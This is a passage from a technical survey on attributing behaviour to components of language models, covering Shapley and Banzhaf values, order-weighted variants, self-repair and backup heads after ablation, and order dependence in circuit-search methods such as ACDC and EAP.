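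The method spread from inequality research to other fields. In *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2025), Audoly, McGee and colleagues list uses in research on disability insurance, home ownership, company output and racial differences in wealth. They still consider the method underused. They value it mainly because economic models are rarely linear, so one-at-a-time scores seldom sum to the total.

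They work through the function

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃.

X₁ gets β₁X₁ because it doesn't interact with the other inputs. X₂ gets β₂X₂ plus half of the joint term β₃X₂X₃. X₃ gets the other half, even though it has no effect unless X₂ is present. No input gets the constant β₀, because it is the baseline.

Audoly and colleagues warn against reading scores as percentages of the total when some scores may be negative. The warning applies to language models too, since some heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's logit.

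### Should joint effects be divided at all?

Biewen objects to dividing a term like β₃X₂X₃ because, he argues, the part of an effect that arises only when two factors are present together belongs to neither separately. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, illustrates this with instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. A sequential method credits the pleasure of drinking it entirely to whichever was added last. The Shapley value would credit half to each, which is fairer but still does not show that neither is any use alone.

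Biewen instead reports the effect of each factor alone and lists every interaction separately. His entries are the interaction terms d(S), so they sum to the total and don't depend on an order.

He applied the scheme to the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. On their own, changes in what the labour market paid for characteristics such as education accounted for 35% of the rise, and tax changes for 25%. Together they accounted for 48%, so their interaction was −12%. The labour-market changes had moved more people to the bottom of the income distribution, where people usually pay no income tax, so the tax cuts affected fewer people.

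The sequential score for taxes ranged from 13% to 28%, depending on the order. The Shapley values were 29% for the labour market and 20% for taxes. These values don't measure the overlap, which a government planning tax cuts would want to know, though Biewen doesn't call them wrong. Shapley values can be computed from the full set of interaction terms, but not the other way round.

Interactions can also hide an effect. Naszodi studied the share of couples in which both partners had the same level of education. In Romania between 1977 and 2011, changing preferences alone would have lowered this share substantially, but their interaction with changing education levels raised it by about as much. A sequential method that credits the interaction to preferences attributes almost no effect to them. The Shapley value would attribute to preferences about half of the decline they would have caused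 alone.

One reply to Biewen is that his list quickly becomes too long. Three factors give seven terms, and each further factor roughly doubles the number, so any account of a whole network has to summarise them somehow.

His scheme also depends on the starting point, even though it doesn't depend on an order. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) describes the "dual" of a game, in which the value of a set is what the whole group loses without it. If we start with an empty cup, water alone adds 0, powder alone adds 0 and the joint term is 1. If we start with a full cup, removing the water, the powder or both lowers the value by 1, so the joint term is −1. The same cup of coffee shows synergy when we start from empty and redundancy when we start from full. The Shapley values are 1/2 in both cases, because reversing every order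 only rearranges the list of orders.

Whether to divide a joint effect depends on what the scores are for. Partners sharing a profit have to divide all of it, and an equal split is reasonable when nothing distinguishes their contributions. A researcher trying to understand a network doesn't have to divide the joint effect. For a handful of strongly interacting heads, the interaction terms and the starting point are more informative than the Shapley values.

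### Copies and the Banzhaf value

Shapley values also depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. In the glove example, A and B together get 1/3 and C gets 2/3. If the researcher instead treats A and B as one component, this becomes the AND case, and the merged component and C get 1/2 each, even though the network hasn't changed. Biewen lists this as a drawback of the Shapley value. It matters for transformers because researchers can choose heads, layers or edges as the components.

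The problem is worse where someone can profit from it. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) consider a market in which people are paid for data they supply to a machine-learning system. A dishonest supplier might submit the same data under two names. Han and colleagues prove that this can increase the supplier's total payment under the Shapley value in games with diminishing returns, where a player adds less as the group grows.

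They compare it with the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i.

In a vote, a member's Banzhaf value is the probability that their vote decides the outcome if the others vote at random. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. It instead satisfies "2-efficiency", which means that merging any two components gives the merged component the sum of their scores. Merging a component with its exact copy restores the original component, so the two copies' scores must add up to the original's score.

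The OR and AND cases show the difference.

| Case | Shapley, all copies of A | Shapley, B | Banzhaf, all copies of A | Banzhaf, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, one A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR, two copies of A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AND, one A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND, two copies of A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Copying A raises its total Shapley value in the OR case but lowers it in the AND case, because either copy can then replace the other, while the behaviour still requires B. With one extra copy, A's total Banzhaf value stays at 1/2, but B's score changes and the scores no longer sum to 1. A's total does not stay at 1/2 with more copies. With three copies of A in the OR case, it falls to 3/8.

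Han and colleagues also compare Shapley and Banzhaf values on a map with 50 customers and 20 possible sites for a facility. Sites with high Shapley values typically have many customers nearby. Sites with high Banzhaf values often have fewer competing sites nearby as well.

For each set S of interacting components, the Banzhaf value gives each member d(S)/2^(|S| − 1), where d(S) is the interaction among them. For a pair, this is half the interaction, as in the Shapley value. The two values therefore agree whenever components interact only in pairs, and any difference between them is evidence of interactions among three or more components.

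The Shapley and Banzhaf values also draw on different ablated models. The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each set the same weight, and most sets contain about half of the components. For GPT-2 small's 156 components, about 95% of the Banzhaf value's weight falls on models with between 65 and 90 of the other 155 intact. It gives almost no weight to the nearly intact models that most resemble the one a researcher wants to explain.

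The case against the Shapley value is weaker for networks than for data markets, because nobody copies attention heads to earn credit. But a trained network may still contain heads that do nearly the same thing. If a researcher already knows which heads belong together, they can correct for this with an extension that Guillermo Owen published in 1977, which averages only over orders that keep each group's members adjacent. With A and B as a group, the glove example has four such orders, in which C scores 1/2 on average and A and B score 1/4 each. Together, A and B get as much as they would as a single component.

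### Giving some orders more weight

Owen's method is a random-order value, which means it assigns a probability to every order and uses those probabilities to average the sequential scores. The Shapley value makes all orders equally probable, while a sequential attribution gives one order a probability of 1. All random-order values satisfy efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity, but unequal probabilities generally break symmetry. Gevaert and Saeys cite Robert Weber's theorem that a weighted average of marginal contributions satisfies efficiency only if it is a random-order value, so choosing weights that make the scores add up amounts to choosing probabilities for the orders.

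Herin and colleagues quote Shapley's description of his value as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". He therefore did not present the equal probability of every order as a discovery about the players. A researcher who knows something about how the players are organised may have reason to use that knowledge.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge about a model's input features to restrict the orders. Their "distal" version allows only orders in which causes come before their effects, and their "proximate" version allows only the reverse. Suppose two features carry identical information and one causes the other. Symmetry gives them equal credit, as *Beyond Shapley* (2026) points out, whereas the distal version gives all of it to the cause. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents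 this as a way to get a sparser explanation. It adds that the method can work with incomplete knowledge, since an analyst who knows only one cause can put that feature first and let the others follow in any order.

Causal knowledge doesn't settle which version to use. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) notes that an analyst might want to credit either root causes or immediate ones. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds a further inconsistency when the model predicts a cause from its effects. Suppose a disease causes inflammation, which causes a fever, and a model predicts the disease from both symptoms. With causes first, inflammation comes before fever, so fever may get no credit even though it is informative on its own. If a model instead predicts cancer from smoking and the lung damage it causes, smoking comes first and gets credit for all the information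 it provides about cancer.

Herin and colleagues derive unequal shares from the measurements themselves. In their field, v(S) is the fraction of a model's output variance that the inputs in S explain. An input that the model never uses can have a positive Shapley value just because it correlates with one that the model does use. Their "proportional marginal effects" give larger shares to inputs with larger leave-one-out scores, so an unused input gets nothing. The attribution is no longer additive, because the shares now depend on v.

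### Does layer order settle the matter?

Earlier layers of a transformer feed later ones, so restoring components in that causal order may seem natural. In the glove example, A and B are in an earlier layer than C.

| Permitted orders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A and B next to each other | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Earlier layer first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later layer first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

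Putting causes first gives all the credit to C, the last step in the chain, but with the two identical features it gave all the credit to the cause. The results differ because whichever component comes last gets the joint term, which is positive if the components are synergistic and negative if they are redundant. Identical features are redundant, while a head and the later head that uses its output are synergistic. The argument for putting causes first with redundant features therefore doesn't apply to steps in a computation.

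"Following the layers" is also ambiguous, because the network's wiring doesn't determine whether to restore the earlier layer first or ablate it first. Restoring it first gives C a score of 1, while ablating it first gives C a score of 0.

A fixed order is reasonable if the research question specifies one. For example, restoring layers from first to last measures how much each layer adds when all earlier layers are intact and all later ones are ablated. It doesn't measure how much of the behaviour each layer is responsible for in general.

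Imposing an order is easier to justify when one contribution is derived from another. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines strict rules about which players must precede others with adjustable weights for the rest. Roughly, the method builds each order from last to first. At each step it chooses among the players that may come last of those remaining, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A correction makes all permitted orders equally likely if the weights are equal.

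A higher weight tends to put a player later in the order, which can raise or lower its score. If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, and no strict rule fixes their order, A comes last three times out of four. A therefore gets 3/4 in the AND case and 1/4 in the OR case.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on eight suppliers of 100 training images each, measuring value by a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 test images. One supplier owned original data, five had altered it or generated new images from it, one had copied images from others, and one had copied images and scrambled their labels. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit because it often counted copies before the originals. When they required originals to come first, the copier's value became negative on a set of handwritten digits. The records of who had copied whom justified that order.

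In their other test, which had no such records, they scored 12 features of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One set of rules put four demographic features before the rest, and a more detailed set added relations such as education before occupation. The scores differed noticeably between the two sets, although the model and value function were the same.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend changing one rule or weight at a time to see which scores move. Most changes to a single rule in the detailed set shifted the scores by less than 5% overall, but a few shifted them much more. The scores for native country and family relationship were the most sensitive to changes in a feature's own weight.

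## Does ablating one component at a time misjudge components that compensate for each other?

Ablating one component can change how the remaining components behave, so the measured effect combines the loss of that component with the changes in the others. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that these changes offset part of the loss, which they call self-repair. A component can therefore have a small leave-one-out score even though it contributes a lot in the intact model.

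### Direct and total effects

A component can affect a token's logit directly, through what it writes to the residual stream, or indirectly, when later components read that output and change what they write. Since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher who holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed can calculate each component's direct effect on a logit without ablating anything.

The total effect includes a component's influence on the logit through every path. To measure it, the researcher ablates the component, recomputes everything downstream and records how far the logit falls. If v is that logit, the total effect is the leave-one-out score.

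Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two. If the stand-in value adds roughly nothing to the logit, their formula becomes

self-repair = direct effect − total effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The 0.3 difference is self-repair, which must come from later components that now add more or subtract less, or from a change in the final normalisation.

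In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. They had expected the total effect to be larger, since an ablation should also harm later components that depend on the missing output.

They describe two simple mechanisms that would produce such a gap. Suppose a component P adds 1 to a logit. In the first mechanism, a later component subtracts whatever P adds, so the logit is 0 whether P is intact or ablated. In the second, a later component does nothing while P is intact and adds 1 when P is ablated, so the logit is 1 either way. P has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0 under both mechanisms, even though the later component opposes P in the first and replaces it in the second.

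### Backup heads

In the first well-documented case, other components seemed to replace the ablated ones. Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which attend to the correct name in an IOI prompt and copy it to the output. When they ablated all three at once to check for duplicates, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affected the output directly in the ablated model, and called the eight with the strongest effects "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads had behaved much like weak name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong name. They guessed that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing components.

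Gong and colleagues measured the same heads again in 2026. When they ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups already had a combined direct effect of 0.57 in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the ablation. When they ablated the name movers but held the backups at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the change in the backups had been offsetting part of the loss.

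Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Adding up the scores from separate ablations would therefore understate the joint effect by almost half.

Single ablations are also poor at finding the backups. If we pick one of the eight backups and one of the other candidate heads at random, a ranking by single-ablation effects puts the backup higher only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gong and colleagues instead measured each head's effect with the name movers intact and again with them ablated, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking put the backup higher 94% of the time. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backup ranked higher 40% of the time on average, so the method depends on ablating the right heads first.

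The comparison somewhat favours Gong and colleagues' method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups based on how they behaved after the name movers were removed. But Gong and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. A backup that is inactive in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that never matters. The growth in a head's effect distinguishes the two because it combines all the interactions between that head and the ablated set.

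### Compensation in other models

McGrath and colleagues tested whether compensation occurs outside IOI. They ran Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time.

McGrath and colleagues found that after some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more to the logit of the model's top answer, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less after an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated.

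In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two kinds of change together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the leave-one-out score of such a layer would be only about 30% of its direct effect. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers reducing their opposition, not from layers replacing the lost contribution.

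Self-repair occurs in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour networks that still work when this happens.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore used resample ablation on individual heads in the open model Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of its training data. They found self-repair in many heads, especially in later layers. They found it in other model families too.

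The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the damage from ablating the head. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

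Before computing its logits, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a factor proportional to the stream's size. A head that supports the correct token often writes in the same direction as other components, so ablating it shrinks the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains.

If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then

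change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop expected from the direct effect, even though no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values. The effect of normalisation also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the change in normalisation scale favoured repair on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them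 under zero ablation.

Some neurons in the last MLP layer counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when the head is ablated. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In more than 40% of the cases that Rushing and Nanda examined in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied between prompts, though, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out.

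Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether the IOI backups are really spare parts. These heads move names in some ordinary text. They also start moving names in IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that each head does the task if its input shows that the task hasn't been done yet, and the name movers usually do it first because they come earlier. On this view, the backups always follow the same rule, and ablation only changes their input.

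### Is compensation a response to damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026), develops a similar idea into a general account. They argue that components that appear to compensate for an ablated one are already coupled to it in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, and a component that switches on in response to damage can look the same in both as one that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

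Instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. The metric was how far the logits for the correct verdict exceeded those for the wrong one.

In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect. They then studied directions downstream of the core. A direction is a small unit, such as a neuron or part of a head, that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

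Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a the difference. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

m − λΔ/2,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At λ = −1 it takes the value from the partner statement, so its signal is fully reversed.

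Replacing an activation with any value w gives a dose of 2(m − w)/Δ, so an ordinary ablation can give different doses to the two statements in a pair. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false statement, which strengthens it. The dose from mean ablation averages about 0 over a balanced set of statements, but for some pairs in their data it was as large as 5.1 in one direction or the other.

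At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured a direction's contribution E by replacing its activation with the one from the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

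One neuron in Mistral has an "own" value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it works against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes only −0.39. Ablating the core would therefore make this neuron appear to repair 0.40 of the margin, although it had only stopped opposing the signal that the ablation removed.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Counterweights make the core's leave-one-out score smaller. Relays make it larger because ablating the core also removes their support.

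Several findings suggest that the directions are always coupled to the core, rather than switching on when it fails. Their contributions changed smoothly from the first reduction in dose. If they were responding to damage, their contributions should have stayed flat until the signal had weakened enough, and then risen. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the results at ½ and −½, depending on the model.

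The model's weights also gave some indication of the coupling before any intervention. Directions whose input weights were better aligned with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. These correlations are weaker evidence of coupling than they appear, because alignment predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, and that contribution already includes the slope.

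Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, with two of the name movers as the core. The intervention could reach ten heads in the published circuit, and seven of them fit the law. All seven were counterweights, including five of the eight backups.

A counterweight in this sense doesn't have to work against the correct answer. For example, a head with an "own" value of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the core's signal is gone, as a dormant backup would. The law can therefore describe both opposition and replacement. It changes the explanation of backup heads, but it doesn't imply that they are redundant or harmful in the intact model.

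### How far does this account reach?

Ahmad and colleagues tested the four larger models on only one task, measured at a single token. They chose the directions in advance because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The choice didn't depend on how the directions responded, but it makes the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays weak evidence about the rest of the network.

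The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating one of the two core name movers gave a dose outside the range for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for the other.

Even inside the range, the test doses of ½ and −½ lie between the doses used to fit the line, so they show that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. A gentle curve through the same three points predicted the results with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a component could have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, which their results do not rule out.

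Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three directions they checked. This seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's account, but the two studies used different interventions. Deleting a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping in an opposite signal can enlarge it. Ahmad and colleagues say that studies of deletion should still control for normalisation.

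In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in IOI prompts. They divided the resulting repair into three parts: reduced opposition from heads known to suppress the predicted name, changes in all other components, and normalisation.

Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression by the known suppressors supplied 0.32 of this, only a third. Other components supplied 0.51 and normalisation 0.14. The 0.51 covers every other head and MLP layer, so it may include other suppressors, and the result doesn't refute a standing coupling.

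In another test, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads but left it available to the rest of the network. The backups barely responded, although they had responded to a full ablation, so they may not simply be reacting to the missing signal. If they are coupled to the retrieval heads, the coupling must run at least partly through other components.

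The amount of compensation also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models by ablating enough retrieval heads in each model to remove a direct effect of 0.5 logits.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Repair | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

In the smaller model, other components compensated for more than the ablation removed, so a score based on this ablation would make the retrieval heads look slightly harmful. In the larger model, the same direct effect would give them a score of 0.38. Much of the difference comes from the suppressing heads, which lowered the logit difference in the intact models by about 1.1 at 410M but only 0.2 at 12B, leaving less suppression to remove in the larger model.

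The larger model, Pythia-12B, still showed compensation. In a separate test, the net response of its other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but the damage grew by about 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from adjusting. Some heads may have been compensating while others added to the damage, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation. All of these results come from templated IOI prompts, so the trend may not hold for other tasks.

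### Ablating a head and an MLP layer together

The most direct test for an interaction is to ablate two components separately and then together. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, did this with an attention head and an MLP layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The study concerns ablation by editing weights, but Khemais ran this test by forcing each component's output to zero, which has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero.

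For each of five pairs of IOI prompts, he searched for a small set of components that carried the behaviour. Only three of the five sets contained both a head and an MLP layer. In each of those three, he compared the joint effect of the first head and first MLP layer that the search had found with the sum of their separate effects.

| Names in the prompts | Gap between joint effect and sum, relative to the separate effects | Joint effect compared with the sum |
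|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 12.4% | Larger |
| Alice and Bob | 32.7% | Larger |
| Sarah and Tom | 6.6% | Smaller |

When two components compensate for each other, ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, because neither can offset the loss of the other. The first two cases fit this pattern. In the third, the joint effect was 0.117 logits smaller than the sum, as we would expect if the two components partly depended on each other.

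Three cases are far too few to establish how common either pattern is. Khemais describes the results as mixed and found no rule that predicts the direction of the interaction. His earlier theorem on the size of such interactions covers only a head and an MLP in the same layer, whereas the components in each pair here were in different layers. The test does show that a head and an MLP several layers apart can interact noticeably in a model that wasn't trained for the purpose.

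### What do the scores credit?

Three simple cases show how compensation affects the scores. In each, a component P has a direct effect of 1, and the baseline is 0. The second component is either a backup that adds 1 only if P is missing, a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 when P is present, or a relay that adds 0.7 when P is present.

| Second component | v with both intact | Leave-one-out, P | Leave-one-out, second | Shapley, P | Shapley, second |
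|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterweight | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Relay | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.35 |

The backup and the counterweight both make P's leave-one-out score smaller than its direct effect, while the relay makes it larger. With the counterweight, the leave-one-out scores sum to −0.4, although the total effect is +0.3.

The leave-one-out score still correctly measures how much removing P alone would change the behaviour. It is misleading as a measure of what P does in the intact model, and a score near zero does not show that P is irrelevant.

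The Shapley value gives P more credit in the first two cases because it also counts P's contribution when the second component is absent. Its value is positive for the backup and negative for the counterweight, so it distinguishes these two kinds of compensation. The sign of the interaction term does not, because the term is negative for both (−1 for the backup and −0.7 for the counterweight), even though the counterweight could never stand in for P.

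But P and its backup get equal Shapley values, as in the OR case, so the values don't show which one acts in the intact model. If there are many backups, they can get most of the credit. Suppose any one of the three name movers and eight backups could produce the whole IOI behaviour alone. Each head would have a Shapley value of 1/11, so the backups would together get 73% of the credit even if they did nothing in the intact model. This is an extreme case, because the real backups are only partial substitutes and already contribute to the behaviour in the intact model.

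Direct effects can help here, because researchers measure them in the intact model. In the backup case, P's direct effect is 1 and the backup's is 0. But direct effects miss any component that works through others. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in Chinchilla 7B had large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the IOI circuit, some heads matter mainly because they steer the name movers' attention away from the wrong name, so ranking heads only by direct effect would overlook them.

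## Do methods that search for circuits depend on the order of removal?

Researchers often want a circuit rather than a score for every component. They usually find one by deleting connections that seem unnecessary until only a small part of the model remains. If two connections can stand in for each other, as the name movers and their backups partly do in GPT-2 small, each seems unnecessary while the other is still there. The search then deletes whichever it tests first.

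### How ACDC builds a circuit

Earlier researchers traced circuits by hand, through long series of ablations. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC takes a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts that lack the cue for it, and a threshold τ. It works as follows.

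1. Represent the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, plus the input and the output. An edge runs from each component to every later component that reads what it wrote.
2. Start at the output and work backwards through the nodes. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Ablate the edge temporarily by giving the receiving component the value that the sender produces on the corrupted prompt. Then measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the reduced model.
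4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back. Test the next edge in whatever is left of the graph.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC is sequential because step 4 deletes edges permanently. It gives the first edge an ordinary leave-one-out score, then scores each later edge in a model that lacks the edges deleted so far.

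The divergence starts at zero, so the final circuit's divergence is the sum of the changes from all the deletions. Each change is smaller than τ, but thousands of them can add up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on Pythia-1.4B with a threshold of τ = 0.00063. The search deleted 97% of the 80,581 edges and ended with a divergence of 0.50, nearly 800 times the threshold.

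This sum excludes the scores of the edges that ACDC keeps, because the search restores each one before testing the next edge. ACDC therefore selects edges without dividing the total effect among them.

### Which edge survives?

Suppose a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.9 and the other name 0.1 as long as at least one of two edges is intact. Without both edges, it gives each name 0.5. ACDC deletes the first edge it tests because the predictions don't change. Removing the second edge as well would raise the divergence from 0 to 0.37, so ACDC keeps it. If the order is reversed, ACDC keeps the other edge instead. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but neither shows that the deleted edge could do the same job.

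If the edges are instead synergistic, so that the model needs both, deleting either one raises the divergence by 0.37. ACDC then keeps both, whichever it tests first. In this example, the order affects the result only when the edges are redundant.

The order can matter even if the two edges don't interact in the network. Suppose the logit difference is 2 and each edge contributes 0.5 to it, regardless of whether the other is present. If KL divergence is computed over only the two names, deleting one edge gives a divergence of 0.015 and deleting both gives 0.067. The second deletion adds 0.052, more than three times as much as the first, because KL divergence is flat near zero and gets steeper as the predictions move away from the intact model's. With a threshold of 0.03, ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other. An order-dependent circuit is therefore not enough to show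 that the network contains redundant parts.

Conmy and colleagues describe the order of removal as a setting that the user has to choose, and report that it changed their results in one experiment. Their default order went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones.

They also found that some measures of behaviour make the problem worse. In an early version of ACDC that used the logit difference on IOI, the reduced model's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, compared with about 3.55 for the known IOI circuit. If the aim is to match the full model, deleting an edge that lowers the logit difference looks helpful when the current value is too high and harmful when it is too low, so the same edge can pass or fail depending on when it is tested.

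### Reordering the heads within a layer

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues tested how much the order matters in practice. They ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small with a fixed threshold of 0.00398, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. That order is arbitrary because the heads run in parallel.

They used both zero ablation and interchange ablation, which takes the stand-in value from a corrupted prompt, as in step 3 above.

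| Ablation | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average circuit size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the correct name above the other, so guessing would give 50%. Chen, Jin and colleagues used only prompts that the full model gets right.

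About half of an average circuit appeared in every run with interchange ablation, but only about 14% did with zero ablation. The numbering of the heads, a meaningless choice, therefore affects which edges ACDC reports. The shares can only fall as researchers try more orders, so they aren't comparable with the overlap between two circuits.

The stand-in value matters here too, since zero ablation produced circuits six times as large at the same threshold. A likely reason is that zeroing an edge adds damage of its own, as Li and Janson found for whole components, so fewer deletions stay below the threshold.

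One way to avoid choosing an order is to score all the edges in the intact model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this by approximation. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and normal activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that activation:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − normal activation) · gradient.

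Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the largest estimated effects. No edge's score depends on an earlier deletion. But the scores estimate leave-one-out effects, so EAP can miss both members of a redundant pair, whereas ACDC would keep one.

EAP doesn't give a unique circuit either. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, and EAP selected different edges. The overlap between circuits fell as they increased k.

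### Noising and denoising

ACDC and EAP normally use noising, which starts from the intact model and corrupts parts of it. The alternative, denoising, starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores parts of it.

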